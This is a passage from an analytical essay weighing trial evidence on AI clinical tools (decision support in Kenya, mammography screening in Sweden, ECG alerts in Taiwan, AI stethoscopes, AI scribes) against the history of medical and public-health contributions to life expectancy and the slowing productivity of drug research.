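Penda had seen this problem in the earlier study. In its first month, clinicians with AI left almost as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians who couldn't see them. The program ran silently in the control group, so the researchers could count the alerts it would have shown. Penda then chose a colleague in each clinic to promote the program, coached clinicians individually, and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent in the AI group and stayed at 40 percent in the control group. Treatment errors were 4 percent lower with AI before this campaign, a difference too small to distinguish from chance,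 and 13 percent lower after it. In the randomized trial, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to get clinicians to use the advice.

Even so, reviewers of the records were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group, with odds about 70 percent higher for each. But the researchers found no improvement in most of the specific decisions they tracked. In both groups, more than three-quarters of patients with a fever received antibiotics. Clinicians started treatment for 17 percent of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure in the AI group and 24 percent in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 5 percent of the people whom clinicians classified as at risk of diabetes were tested for it.

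These last results suggest that AI advice alone may not control blood pressure. The trial doesn't show why so few patients started treatment. Some may have needed a second reading, and some could have later joined Penda's separate program for long-term blood pressure care. Others may have been unwilling to pay for years of drugs while feeling well. That unwillingness is a delivery barrier, and better advice to the clinician does little to address it.

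### How many patients a trial would need

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 percent to 1 percent, which was optimistic. In the earlier study, AI Consult prevented about 13 percent of treatment errors. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented harmful errors at the same rate as harmless ones, the failure rate would drop by about 13 percent, from 2 percent to 1.74 percent.

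Halving the difference that a trial has to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs. Using the trial's own assumptions about clustering and dropouts, and the usual 80 percent statistical power, one can estimate the numbers:

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.0 percent (the trial's plan) | 9,000 |
| 2.0 to 1.5 percent | about 36,000 |
| 2.0 to 1.74 percent | about 140,000 |

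The middle row matches the researchers' best estimate of the effect, five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial of 9,691 people could easily miss a benefit of that size.

Effects on deaths and hospital admissions are even harder to measure. The AI group had 14 of these events and the control group had 17. Two outside academics calculated that detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. At four cents a patient, the AI for a trial of that size would cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the money would go to enrolling and following up patients, so the testing constraint slows research on AI tools too.

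### Reading mammograms in Sweden

Breast cancer screening is a more promising place to save labor, because so much of the work is reading images. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI scored each mammogram in one group for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read the other group's mammograms in the usual way.

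*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and some are tumors that the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

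MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers set that margin at 20 percent more interval cancers. The measured rate was 12 percent lower with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The method passed because the top of that range was below the 20 percent margin. But the range includes no difference, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

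The saving in labor is much clearer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI cut the radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44 percent. Breast radiologists are in short supply, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, predicts that their workload will grow as new guidelines extend screening to more age groups. AI therefore relieves a labor bottleneck in at least one task, reading mammograms.

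The health benefit is less certain. AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. That is about 75 additional cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). If both differences are real, most of the additional cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Later screening would have found some of them. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them (overdiagnosis) led to unnecessary treatment.

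An expert panel takes the more favorable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), pointing out that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that women benefited from early detection. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 compared with 48. These results are encouraging, but the numbers are small.

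The rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because sensitivity in this trial is the share of all known cancers that screening detected, and finding more harmless tumors also raises that share. With no change in interval cancers, the additional detections would still have raised sensitivity to about 78 percent.

MASAI did not use deaths as an endpoint, and two years of follow-up would have been too short to do so. The trial supports a forecast that screening programs can do the same work with far fewer readings. The health benefit depends on what radiologists do with the time saved. If they use it to shorten the wait for a biopsy or to screen women who now get no invitation, the benefit could be larger than any MASAI measured. If the program employs fewer radiologists instead, the gain is mostly financial.

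### Alerts from heart tracings

The strongest evidence that AI can save lives comes from a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan, described in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024). Software used each patient's ECG to estimate the risk of death, and physicians of patients in the AI group received a warning when the risk was high.

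Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3 percent in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The confidence interval ran from a 1 percent to a 30 percent reduction in the death rate, so the result was barely statistically significant. The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk tracings, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

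Among the high-risk patients, 2.4 percent of the control group died of heart problems, compared with 0.2 percent of the AI group. Luck probably exaggerated this difference. The confidence interval is very wide, and a warning is unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten cardiac deaths, since some of these patients would die even with prompt care. Luck may also have inflated the overall effect on mortality.

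Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, suggests in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that the benefit may have come from the additional time clinicians spent with patients rather than from the predictions. Both could have contributed, because the predictions determined which patients received the extra attention. But if Khera is right, the AI saved lives by prompting clinicians to do more work. High-risk patients in the AI group received more intensive care, and a hospital with no spare beds or nurses might benefit much less from the same warnings.

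Another Taiwanese trial found more disease but no fall in deaths. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested software that looks for a weakly pumping heart, randomizing 13,631 hospital patients who were not under a cardiologist's care. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5 percent of the AI group and 1.1 percent of the control group. Doctors in the AI group ordered no more heart scans overall, but they chose the patients better. Among high-risk patients who were scanned, 34 percent of the AI group had a weak heart, compared with 20 percent of the control group. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had found evidence in medical records that doctors might be able to choose patients better for heart attack testing too.

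Mortality within 30 days was nearly equal, at 4.3 and 4.5 percent, but this is little evidence about the value of the diagnoses. AI added about 4 diagnoses for every 1,000 patients. Even if treatment had prevented a death within 30 days for each of those patients, mortality would have fallen by only 0.4 percentage points, and the trial couldn't rule out a fall of about 0.7 points.

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (2026) pools this trial with one from the United States and one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Together they show a 36 percent increase in new diagnoses. In Nigeria, clinicians using AI found a weak heart in 4.1 percent of the women, compared with 2.0 percent under usual care, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025). That review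 also describes a trial of 43,234 patients in which AI read ECGs for signs of a major heart attack. For patients in the emergency department, the median time from arrival to the opening of the blocked artery was 82 minutes with AI and 96 without it. Heart muscle dies while the artery stays blocked, so a benefit to patients is plausible.

### A stethoscope that doctors rarely used

A much larger British trial found no effect. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, gave AI stethoscopes to 96 general practices and compared them with 109 others. The practices had more than 1.5 million registered patients. The device records heart sounds and a short ECG, which software checks for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), and valve disease.

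After a year, the rate of heart failure diagnosis was 6 percent lower in practices with the stethoscope than in the other practices, a difference within the range of chance. Practices with the stethoscope also didn't diagnose more cases in the community, before patients were hospitalized.

The practices had recorded only 12,725 examinations with the device, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients, and use declined over time because the device didn't fit into the clinicians' routine. An analysis that adjusted for who had been examined with the stethoscope found 2.3 times as much heart failure and 3.5 times as much atrial fibrillation as in the control group. The statistics blog StatsChat (2026) notes that this comparison no longer has the protection of randomization. Doctors are probably more likely to use the stethoscope when they already suspect something is wrong, and it's hard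 to adjust for that suspicion.

The trial is good evidence that handing out the device isn't enough, but weak evidence about what would happen if doctors used it routinely. A forecaster who multiplies a tool's accuracy by the number of patients will overestimate its effect if doctors don't use it.

### Scribes and doctors' time

AI scribes record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note, which the doctor then corrects. They don't give medical advice, so their main effect should be to save labor. American physicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, so the potential saving is large.

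The measured time savings from AI scribes are small so far. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to neither. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5 percent among doctors with Nabla, relative to the control group, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot had no significant saving. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla's users cut 41 seconds from each note, while doctors without a scribe cut 18 seconds over the same two months.

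One reason is that doctors used the scribes in only about 30 percent of visits. They reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload, but they knew whether they had a scribe, which can affect survey answers. In a trial at the University of Wisconsin, scribes saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), rates the overall evidence that scribes save time as low-certainty.

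Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted an AI scribe. Adopters mostly volunteered and weren't randomly assigned, but the researchers compared their changes over time with those of colleagues who had no scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a 10 percent reduction. Their work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. Those who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes.

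Adopters also provided about half a visit more per week, an increase of 1.7 percent. This is marginal care for people who can already see a doctor. RAND's free plan increased such care by far more and had little effect on average health, so a 1.7 percent increase is unlikely to improve health measurably. Half a visit could be worth more where people wait months for an appointment. According to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, a commentary published with the research raised the question of whether even larger time savings would make patients better off.

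### Two explanations for the null results

A skeptic can take the Kenyan trial as evidence that cognitive labor was never the bottleneck in health. Reviewers in the earlier study found treatment errors in more than half of visits without AI, yet treatment failed for only about 2 percent of patients in the trial. Most of the errors therefore did no visible harm within two weeks. Many of these patients had infections that would probably have cleared up anyway, even if the clinician prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic or took an incomplete history. Good decisions matter more for chronic disease, but too few of those patients got a test or started treatment for better advice to have much chance of working.

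More of the evidence fits the alternative explanation that the tool was weak, clinicians were free to ignore it, and the patients weren't very ill.

GPT-4o missed many problems. Korom and colleagues' reviewers found a treatment error in 34 percent of the visits in which AI Consult ended with a green light for treatment. Some of these were probably matters of opinion, since the reviewers often disagreed with each other, but the rate is high for visits that the program had passed. Penda had chosen the model partly for its speed, because clinicians found it awkward to change a plan they had already explained to the patient. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and AI Consult cost only four cents a patient, so a more expensive model would be affordable.

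Doctors also don't necessarily benefit from access to a model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The model may have had little information that the doctors lacked, or the doctors may not have used the information it had.

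Severity of illness is probably the most important difference between the two trials. Agweyu and colleagues excluded people who needed emergency care, and only 1.5 percent of their patients were over 55. In the Taiwanese mortality trial, more than 4 percent of the control group died within 90 days, and the AI's warnings went to hospital physicians who could respond at once. AI therefore had far more opportunity to prevent harm in the Taiwanese trial, and any benefit was far easier to detect.

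The null results are therefore weak evidence against the view that better judgment improves health. They do count against the more specific forecast that adding advice to ordinary primary care, with no other changes, will bring large benefits within weeks. The Kenyan trial makes it unlikely that AI Consult halved treatment failures, but it does not settle whether AI Consult would do more over several years or in clinics where care was worse at the start. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and before AI Consult existed, a program of simple reminders had helped raise their adherence to treatment guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent.

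The tools in these trials also left treatment to a clinician. Software that treated patients directly or renewed their prescriptions wouldn't depend on clinicians to act on its advice, which those in Kenya often didn't do. It could help people whose drugs run out because they can't get an appointment, though not those who stop because of the price, as in Chandra and colleagues' study. But there would be no clinician to reject bad advice. If a system acted on every red alert in the Kenyan sample, about 1 in 24 of its actions would be unsafe or inappropriate by the reviewers' judgment, so results from advisory tools can't establish that an autonomous one would be safe.

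## Where past gains in length of life came from

Trials of AI in clinics have lasted a few years at most, but the historical record is much longer and covers great growth in both medical knowledge and the amount of care. *Two Hundred Years of Health and Medical Care* (Catillon, Cutler and Getzen, 2018) puts American life expectancy at birth at 43 years in 1800, 49 in 1900 and 79 in 2014. For forecasts of AI, it matters how much of that gain came from discoveries and how much from spreading treatments doctors already had.

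### Why the shares depend on the method

Suppose a disease kills 100 people a year. Then people smoke less, so half as many get the disease, and a new drug halves the risk of death for those who do. Deaths fall to 25. Either change alone would have prevented 50 deaths, but together they prevented 75. A historian who counts smoking first will credit the drop in smoking with preventing 50 deaths and the drug with preventing 25, while one who counts the drug first will reverse the shares. Both calculations are correct, so better data can't settle how to divide the credit.

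Researchers also have to decide what belongs in each category. If a pill lowers a patient's cholesterol, one researcher may count the drop as treatment and another as a reduction in risk factors. Published shares can therefore help rule out extreme views, but a difference of ten percentage points between two studies may not be meaningful.

### Before doctors had effective drugs

The British physician Thomas McKeown made the best-known case that medicine contributed little to longer lives. He showed that deaths from tuberculosis fell by 80 percent before doctors had any effective treatment for it, and that other infectious diseases followed a similar pattern. He also dismissed public health measures as an explanation, because most of the decline seemed to come too early for them to have had much effect. He concluded that people lived longer because they ate better.

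*The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006) describes McKeown's case for nutrition as an argument by elimination, and many historians doubt that he was right to rule out public health. The economist Robert Fogel looked for more direct evidence and found that Europeans' calorie intake had risen by more than a third since the mid-1700s, and that people in most of Europe had become at least ten centimeters taller. Using the relation between body size and mortality, he estimated that better nutrition accounted for nearly all of the decline in deaths up to the late nineteenth century and half of the decline over the next century.

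There are good objections to Fogel too. From the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, English aristocrats lived no longer than everyone else, though they presumably ate better. Infections such as diarrhea also stop children from absorbing food, so less disease can make people taller, just as better nutrition can reduce disease. Colgrove (2002), in *The McKeown thesis*, judges that later research has largely discredited McKeown's conclusions.

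Many of McKeown's critics favor clean water as the explanation, but its effect is hard to measure. American cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, so David Cutler and the economist Grant Miller could compare deaths in 13 cities between 1900 and 1936. In 2005 they credited clean water with 43 percent of the decline. Catillon and colleagues later noted that this figure comes from dividing a change in logarithms by a change in percentages, and that a consistent calculation gives 35 percent.

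Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, found that filtration reduced infant deaths by 11 to 12 percent and that none of the other measures they studied, such as sewage treatment and milk standards, seemed to help. In a reply with the same title, Cutler and Miller (2022) corrected mistakes in their data and still credited filtration with 38 percent of the decline in total deaths. According to *Racial Inequality in the Prime of Life*, a study of infectious disease in American cities, the two teams agree closely about typhoid, but filtration's effect on total deaths is no longer statistically significant in Anderson and colleagues' version. In a Cato Institute brief, Anderson and colleagues offer an "educated guess" that better living conditions and nutrition explain the decline. So a century later, economists using largely the same records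 still disagree about whether clean water explains more than a third of the decline or very little of it.

McKeown's claim that doctors contributed little has held up better than his claim about food. Catillon and colleagues found that between 1900 and 1936, deaths fell slightly more slowly in cities that had more doctors per person. Doctors didn't settle at random, so this doesn't show that they did harm, but there is no sign of a large benefit. A doctor in 1910 could diagnose pneumonia but do very little to treat it, which was a knowledge bottleneck.

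Sulfa drugs, the first widely used medicines against bacterial infection, arrived in the late 1930s. They work against pneumonia and scarlet fever but not tuberculosis, so economists could use tuberculosis as a comparison. Catillon and colleagues cite estimates that sulfa drugs lowered total mortality by 2 to 3 percent between 1937 and 1945. Total mortality fell by 16 percent in those years, so the drugs account for 10 to 20 percent of the decline.

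There is no such comparison for penicillin, which followed in the 1940s. About 50,000 American soldiers died of respiratory infections in the First World War and 1,265 in the Second, but the earlier figure includes deaths from the 1918 flu pandemic. A study of Sweden and Finland found that the trend in deaths did not change when penicillin arrived.

### Heart disease

In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson says that nutrition, sanitation and wealth explain the historical gains in lifespan better than medicine does. That view is defensible for the years before 1935 but weak for the period since 1960, when most of the gain in rich countries came from fewer deaths from heart disease and stroke. Cutler and colleagues attribute 70 percent of the seven-year rise in American life expectancy between 1960 and 2000 to the decline in these deaths, and as much as two-thirds of that decline to medical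 advances.

The most detailed accounting is by Ford, Ajani and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*. They calculated that 341,745 more Americans would have died of coronary disease in 2000 if the death rate at each age had stayed at its 1980 level. They then estimated how many of these deaths each treatment had prevented. For example, hospitals admitted about 102,280 men aged 55 to 64 with heart attacks in 2000. Of these men, 84 percent received aspirin, which lowers the risk of death by 15 percent, and about 5.4 percent would normally die within a year. Aspirin therefore prevented

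102,280 × 0.84 × 0.15 × 0.054 ≈ 696 deaths.

Ford and colleagues added up dozens of such products. They credited treatments with 47 percent of the decline and changes in risk factors, such as smoking and cholesterol, with 44 percent, and couldn't explain the remaining 9 percent. Each product multiplies four uncertain numbers, so small errors compound. The treatment share was 19 percent with every input at its low end and 94 percent with every input at its high end. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the nearly even split is less certain than it looks. Studies of other rich countries, some using the same model, credited treatment with 23 to 46 percent of the decline.

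Guo, Cutler and colleagues (2017), in the conference abstract *WHY HAVE WE BEEN DYING LESS FROM CORONARY HEART DISEASE*, found a problem with how Ford and colleagues estimated the risk-factor half. Ford and colleagues had measured blood pressure and cholesterol among people not taking drugs for them, to avoid counting the drugs' effects twice. But people leave that group when they start treatment, which can lower its average. For example, if eight untreated people have a blood pressure of 120 and two have 160, the average is 128. If one of the two starts treatment, the average among the other nine drops to about 124, although nobody has adopted healthier habits.

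After correcting for this, Guo and colleagues credited treatment with 66 percent of the prevented deaths that their model explains. That share is higher than Ford's because the number credited to risk factors fell from about 150,000 to 81,000 and because it leaves out the unexplained part of the decline. Their estimate of the deaths prevented by treatment is the same as Ford's, 159,330. Of the full decline of 341,745, treatment still accounts for 47 percent and risk factors for 24 percent, while about 30 percent is unexplained.

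### American life expectancy from 1990 to 2015

Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020), in *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care*, extended this kind of accounting to the twelve causes of death that did most to change American life expectancy, which rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. They credited public health with 44 percent of the gain, drugs with 35 percent and other medical care with 13 percent. Unexplained changes, mainly a rise in recorded deaths from dementia, subtracted 7 percent. (The total is 85 percent because they didn't study the smaller causes of death.)

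Buxbaum and colleagues define "public health" as any identifiable reduction in risk that didn't come from medical care, such as less smoking, safer cars and putting babies to sleep on their backs. Public health ranks above drugs only because they counted opioid overdoses, including those from heroin and illegal fentanyl, as harm done by drugs. When they counted these deaths as a failure of public health instead, the two shares swapped, with 44 percent for drugs and 35 percent for public health.

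Some of the other inputs are rough. For HIV they relied mainly on a survey of sixteen physicians, and for car accidents they used the death rate of white infants as a stand-in for the quality of medical technology. All four authors reported grants from the American drug industry's trade association. Cutler also wrote or co-wrote most of the accounts described here, so their agreement that modern medicine matters is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

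### Survival after diagnosis

Looking only at people who are already ill avoids some of these problems. Healthier habits prevent heart attacks, but they help much less once an attack has begun. Alexander uses this approach to argue against Hanson, citing data in which the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell from 20 percent in 1995 to 12.4 percent in 2015. Catillon and colleagues report that mortality in the month after a heart attack has fallen by 75 percent since 1950, when the standard treatment was bed rest.

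Heart attack mortality may have fallen partly because the patients changed. Their average age rose by 2.7 years in the data Alexander cites, so younger patients don't explain the decline. But around 2000, hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test, for a protein called troponin, which detects small heart attacks that doctors used to miss. Suppose 20 of 100 patients used to die, and the new test adds 30 mild cases, of whom one dies. Mortality would then fall from 20 to 16 percent without any improvement in care. An effect of that size would explain about half of the decline since 1995. It can't explain most of the decline since 1950, and trials have shown that several of the newer treatments save lives.

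Cancer survival is harder to interpret because earlier diagnosis can raise the five-year survival rate without lengthening anyone's life. If a woman would die of a tumor at 70 whatever doctors did, she survives for three years if they find it at 67 and seven if they find it at 63. Alexander accepts that this accounts for some of the improvement, especially in prostate cancer. But he points to childhood cancers, where survival has also improved, and to leukemia, where patients have become about twice as likely to survive and trials of the drug imatinib gave excellent results.

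American doctors hardly screened for lung cancer before 2015, so earlier detection probably explains little of the rise in survival before then. Buxbaum and colleagues report that five-year survival rose from 13 to 18 percent between 1990 and 2015, with little change in how advanced tumors were at diagnosis. The improvement therefore seems real but small. They credit 81 percent of the fall in lung cancer deaths to fewer people getting the disease, mostly because fewer people smoked.

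Catillon and colleagues cite Cutler's estimate that screening produced 35 percent of the overall fall in cancer deaths, changes in behavior 23 percent, and better treatment 20 percent. Survival data therefore support a large role for treatment in heart disease and a smaller one in cancer.

### New drugs or wider use of old ones

A gain from medicine could come from a new treatment or from giving an existing treatment to more people. Buxbaum and colleagues note that both happened but don't estimate how much each contributed. Their figures allow a rough estimate. Multiplying the years of life gained from each cause by the share they credit to drugs gives the following.

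| Cause of death | Life expectancy gained through drugs, 1990–2015 | Were the main drugs on sale by 1990? |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease | 0.92 years | Mostly (blood pressure drugs, statins) |
| Stroke | 0.20 years | Mostly (the same drugs and warfarin) |
| HIV | 0.18 years | No |
| Breast, colorectal and lung cancer | 0.13 years | Some of them |
| Infant deaths | 0.06 years | Mostly |

Coronary disease and stroke make up about three-quarters of the total of roughly 1.5 years. So most of the gain from drugs in this period came from kinds of drugs that American doctors could already prescribe in 1990. HIV is the clear exception. Effective drug combinations became widely available in 1996, and 71 percent of the fall in HIV deaths between the epidemic's peak and 2015 happened in 1996 and 1997.

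Doctors in 2015 knew things about the same pills that doctors in 1990 didn't, so this is weaker support than it seems for the view that AI could improve health by delivering known treatments. Statins went on sale in the United States in 1987, but the first large trial to show that they reduce deaths from all causes didn't report its results until 1994. Much of their later spread followed from that trial and others like it. In such cases, the testing constraint delayed knowledge of who should take an existing drug.

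Steroids for women about to give birth prematurely are a better example of slow delivery. A trial in New Zealand showed in 1972 that they help babies' lungs mature and save lives, yet most American doctors didn't start using them until the 1990s. The drug was cheap, and an obstetrician needed only to know about the evidence and trust it. An AI system that read the literature and prompted doctors to use the steroids might have saved many babies in the intervening years, if the doctors had followed its advice.

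The share of the benefit that comes from discovery rather than delivery also depends on the length of the period. Over 25 years, most of the benefit comes from existing treatments because new ones take so long to spread, but over a century, nearly every treatment in use by the end was introduced along the way. A forecast for the 2030s should therefore give more weight to delivery than a forecast for 2100 should.

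Poor countries after the Second World War provide the best example of rapid delivery. Cutler and colleagues describe how antibiotics, immunization, clean water and mosquito control, which the West had developed over many years, reached the rest of the world in a few decades. Life expectancy in India and China has risen by nearly 30 years since 1950, and in some countries it rose by more than a year per calendar year. Most of this work didn't require doctors, and international agencies ran many of the campaigns from abroad. The scarce inputs were therefore probably organization, money and political will more than medical judgment.

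Delivering medical care has become more expensive in rich countries. Catillon and colleagues estimate that medical spending per year of life gained in the United States rose in every decade after 1955, though it seems to have leveled off over the last two decades.

### GLP-1 drugs from discovery to delivery

Semaglutide, a recent drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, went through both stages. Like other GLP-1 drugs, it imitates a gut hormone that helps control blood sugar and reduces appetite. Scientists identified the hormone in the 1980s, but the body destroys it within minutes, so it was useless as an ordinary medicine. In the early 1990s the endocrinologist John Eng found a similar but longer-lasting molecule in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. A synthetic version went on sale for diabetes in 2005, and chemists at several companies worked on drugs that patients could inject less often.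 American regulators approved semaglutide for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021.

In STEP 1, the main trial of semaglutide for obesity, people taking the drug lost about 15 percent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with about 2 percent on a placebo. Doctors in the RAND experiment had no comparable treatment to offer. Testing also took years. SELECT, a trial with 17,604 patients, started in 2018 and showed in 2023 that the drug reduces heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 percent in overweight people with heart disease.

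After 2021, the limit was getting the drug to patients. Wegovy (semaglutide) had an American list price of about $1,350 a month, and many insurers refused to cover drugs for weight loss. Demand exceeded what the factories could make, and semaglutide was on the official American shortage list from 2022 until early 2025. The manufacturers have since built more capacity and cut prices for patients who pay out of pocket.

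Many patients also stop taking GLP-1 drugs, some because of nausea or cost. In American health records from 2018 to 2023, about two-thirds of people without diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug stopped within a year. In the year after stopping, participants in a follow-up to the STEP 1 trial regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

Very little of this is a labor bottleneck. Writing the prescription takes minutes, and online clinics were soon writing them in large numbers. AI might help patients manage side effects or fight their insurer, but most of the barriers were price, factory capacity and the patient's own choice.

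### Is the economy too small?

The shortage of semaglutide fits a third position, that medicine is limited mainly by the size of the world economy rather than by doctors or research. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for this position in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*. They think that extending human life past 120 will take technologies such as machines that repair cells molecule by molecule, and that these will need industries that don't exist yet. In their view, AI would help medicine most by supplying workers to the whole economy, and AI that only does medical research would be "necessary but insufficient".

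Their main example is the MRI scanner. They argue that no amount of spending on medical research would have let anyone mass-produce one in 1925. A modern scanner needs superconducting magnets cooled by liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and affordable computers to turn the signals into images. Reliable helium plants didn't exist until the middle of the century, and suitable computers arrived in the 1970s.

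Knowledge was missing too. In 1925 nobody had discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, the effect the scanner measures. Physicists first detected it in ordinary matter in 1946, and Paul Lauterbur published the method for turning it into an image in 1973. A much richer world in 1925 would have had more helium, but nobody would have known to build a scanner that used it. Helium wasn't strictly necessary, since some early scanners used ordinary electromagnets and made useful but cruder images. The computers and the imaging method arrived at about the same time, so it's hard to say that either alone determined when the scanner was invented. The electronics and computers did come from other industries, as Barnett and colleagues say, and medical research alone would probably not have produced them.

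Knowledge and labor bottlenecks are easier to separate in the history of penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, and Barnett and colleagues say it remained largely a laboratory curiosity until wartime industry learned to produce it in bulk. But the obstacle in the 1930s came before mass production. Nobody had purified enough penicillin to show that it could cure an infected animal, and few people were trying. A small team at Oxford did both in 1940 with modest equipment. Production became the limit only after that. The team's first patient, a policeman, improved but died in 1941 after the supply ran out.

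American companies were making penicillin in large quantities by 1944. They needed big fermentation tanks and engineers who could run them, which supports Barnett and colleagues. They also needed discoveries, including a better nutrient broth and a more productive mold that government scientists found on a melon. Mass production came sixteen years after Fleming's discovery. About twelve of those years passed before anyone knew the drug was worth producing, and the industrial stage took about four.

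The sulfa drugs are a clearer counterexample. A chemist first made sulfanilamide in 1908, and the dye industry could have produced it by the ton, but nobody knew until 1935 that it cured infections. For 27 years only this knowledge was missing, and researchers gained it by testing compounds on infected animals. Advice to put babies to sleep on their backs needed no industry. Buxbaum and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the fall in American infant deaths between 1990 and 2015 to the decline in sudden infant death, which they credit mainly to that advice.

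Comparisons between countries are also evidence against a simple link between wealth and health. China in 2000 had the average income of the United States in the 1880s but the life expectancy of the United States in 1970. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated that rising incomes explain only about 15 percent of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Cutler and colleagues found almost no relationship between a country's economic growth and its gains in life expectancy from 1960 to 2000.

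Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that China didn't have to invent antibiotics or build the first factories for them. Their claim is about what the whole world can invent and make, and comparing countries that share the same inventions provides little evidence about that. The comparison shows how much health a poor country can gain from what already exists. They hardly consider such gains in their essay because they are aiming for far longer lives.

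Their argument is most plausible for treatments that are hard to manufacture, such as cell-repairing machines. It is weaker for a pill against Alzheimer's disease, which existing factories could probably make within a few years if anyone knew which drug would work. The three authors also have a commercial interest. They founded Mechanize, which builds simulated tasks for training AI models to automate software engineering, and their essay ends by advertising jobs there. That doesn't make them wrong about penicillin, but it is a reason to examine their inference that automating software will advance medicine because medicine needs industry. They describe the benefit as indirect, and neither of their historical cases shows how large it would be.

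## The record of drug research and of AI-designed drugs

The fourth step of the skeptical argument is that a shortage of thinking is only one of the things holding back new knowledge. The long record of drug research provides a test of this claim. Since 1950, companies have hired many more scientists and given them far better tools, and AI would roughly repeat both changes.

### Eroom's law

The added labor and tools brought few additional drugs. In 2012 Jack Scannell, who studies the drug industry, and three colleagues counted how many new drugs American regulators had approved for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, so a dollar of research spending in 2010 bought about a hundredth as many new drugs as in 1950. They named the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes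 the rapid improvement of computer chips. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* puts the cost of a new drug in 2010 at $2.17 billion, including the cost of failures.

Many research tools improved greatly over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold.

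A skeptic can reasonably expect AI to repeat this pattern, making the early steps cheaper without producing many more drugs. But the record has no control group, so research may have become harder for other reasons, and the decline might have been steeper without the new tools.

In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes for the decline in drug research productivity. Regulators had become more cautious. Companies had tended to respond to problems by spending more, and had put too much faith in basic research and mass screening of compounds. The last cause was competition from old drugs, which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem because a new songwriter would struggle if every Beatles record were free and nobody tired of them.

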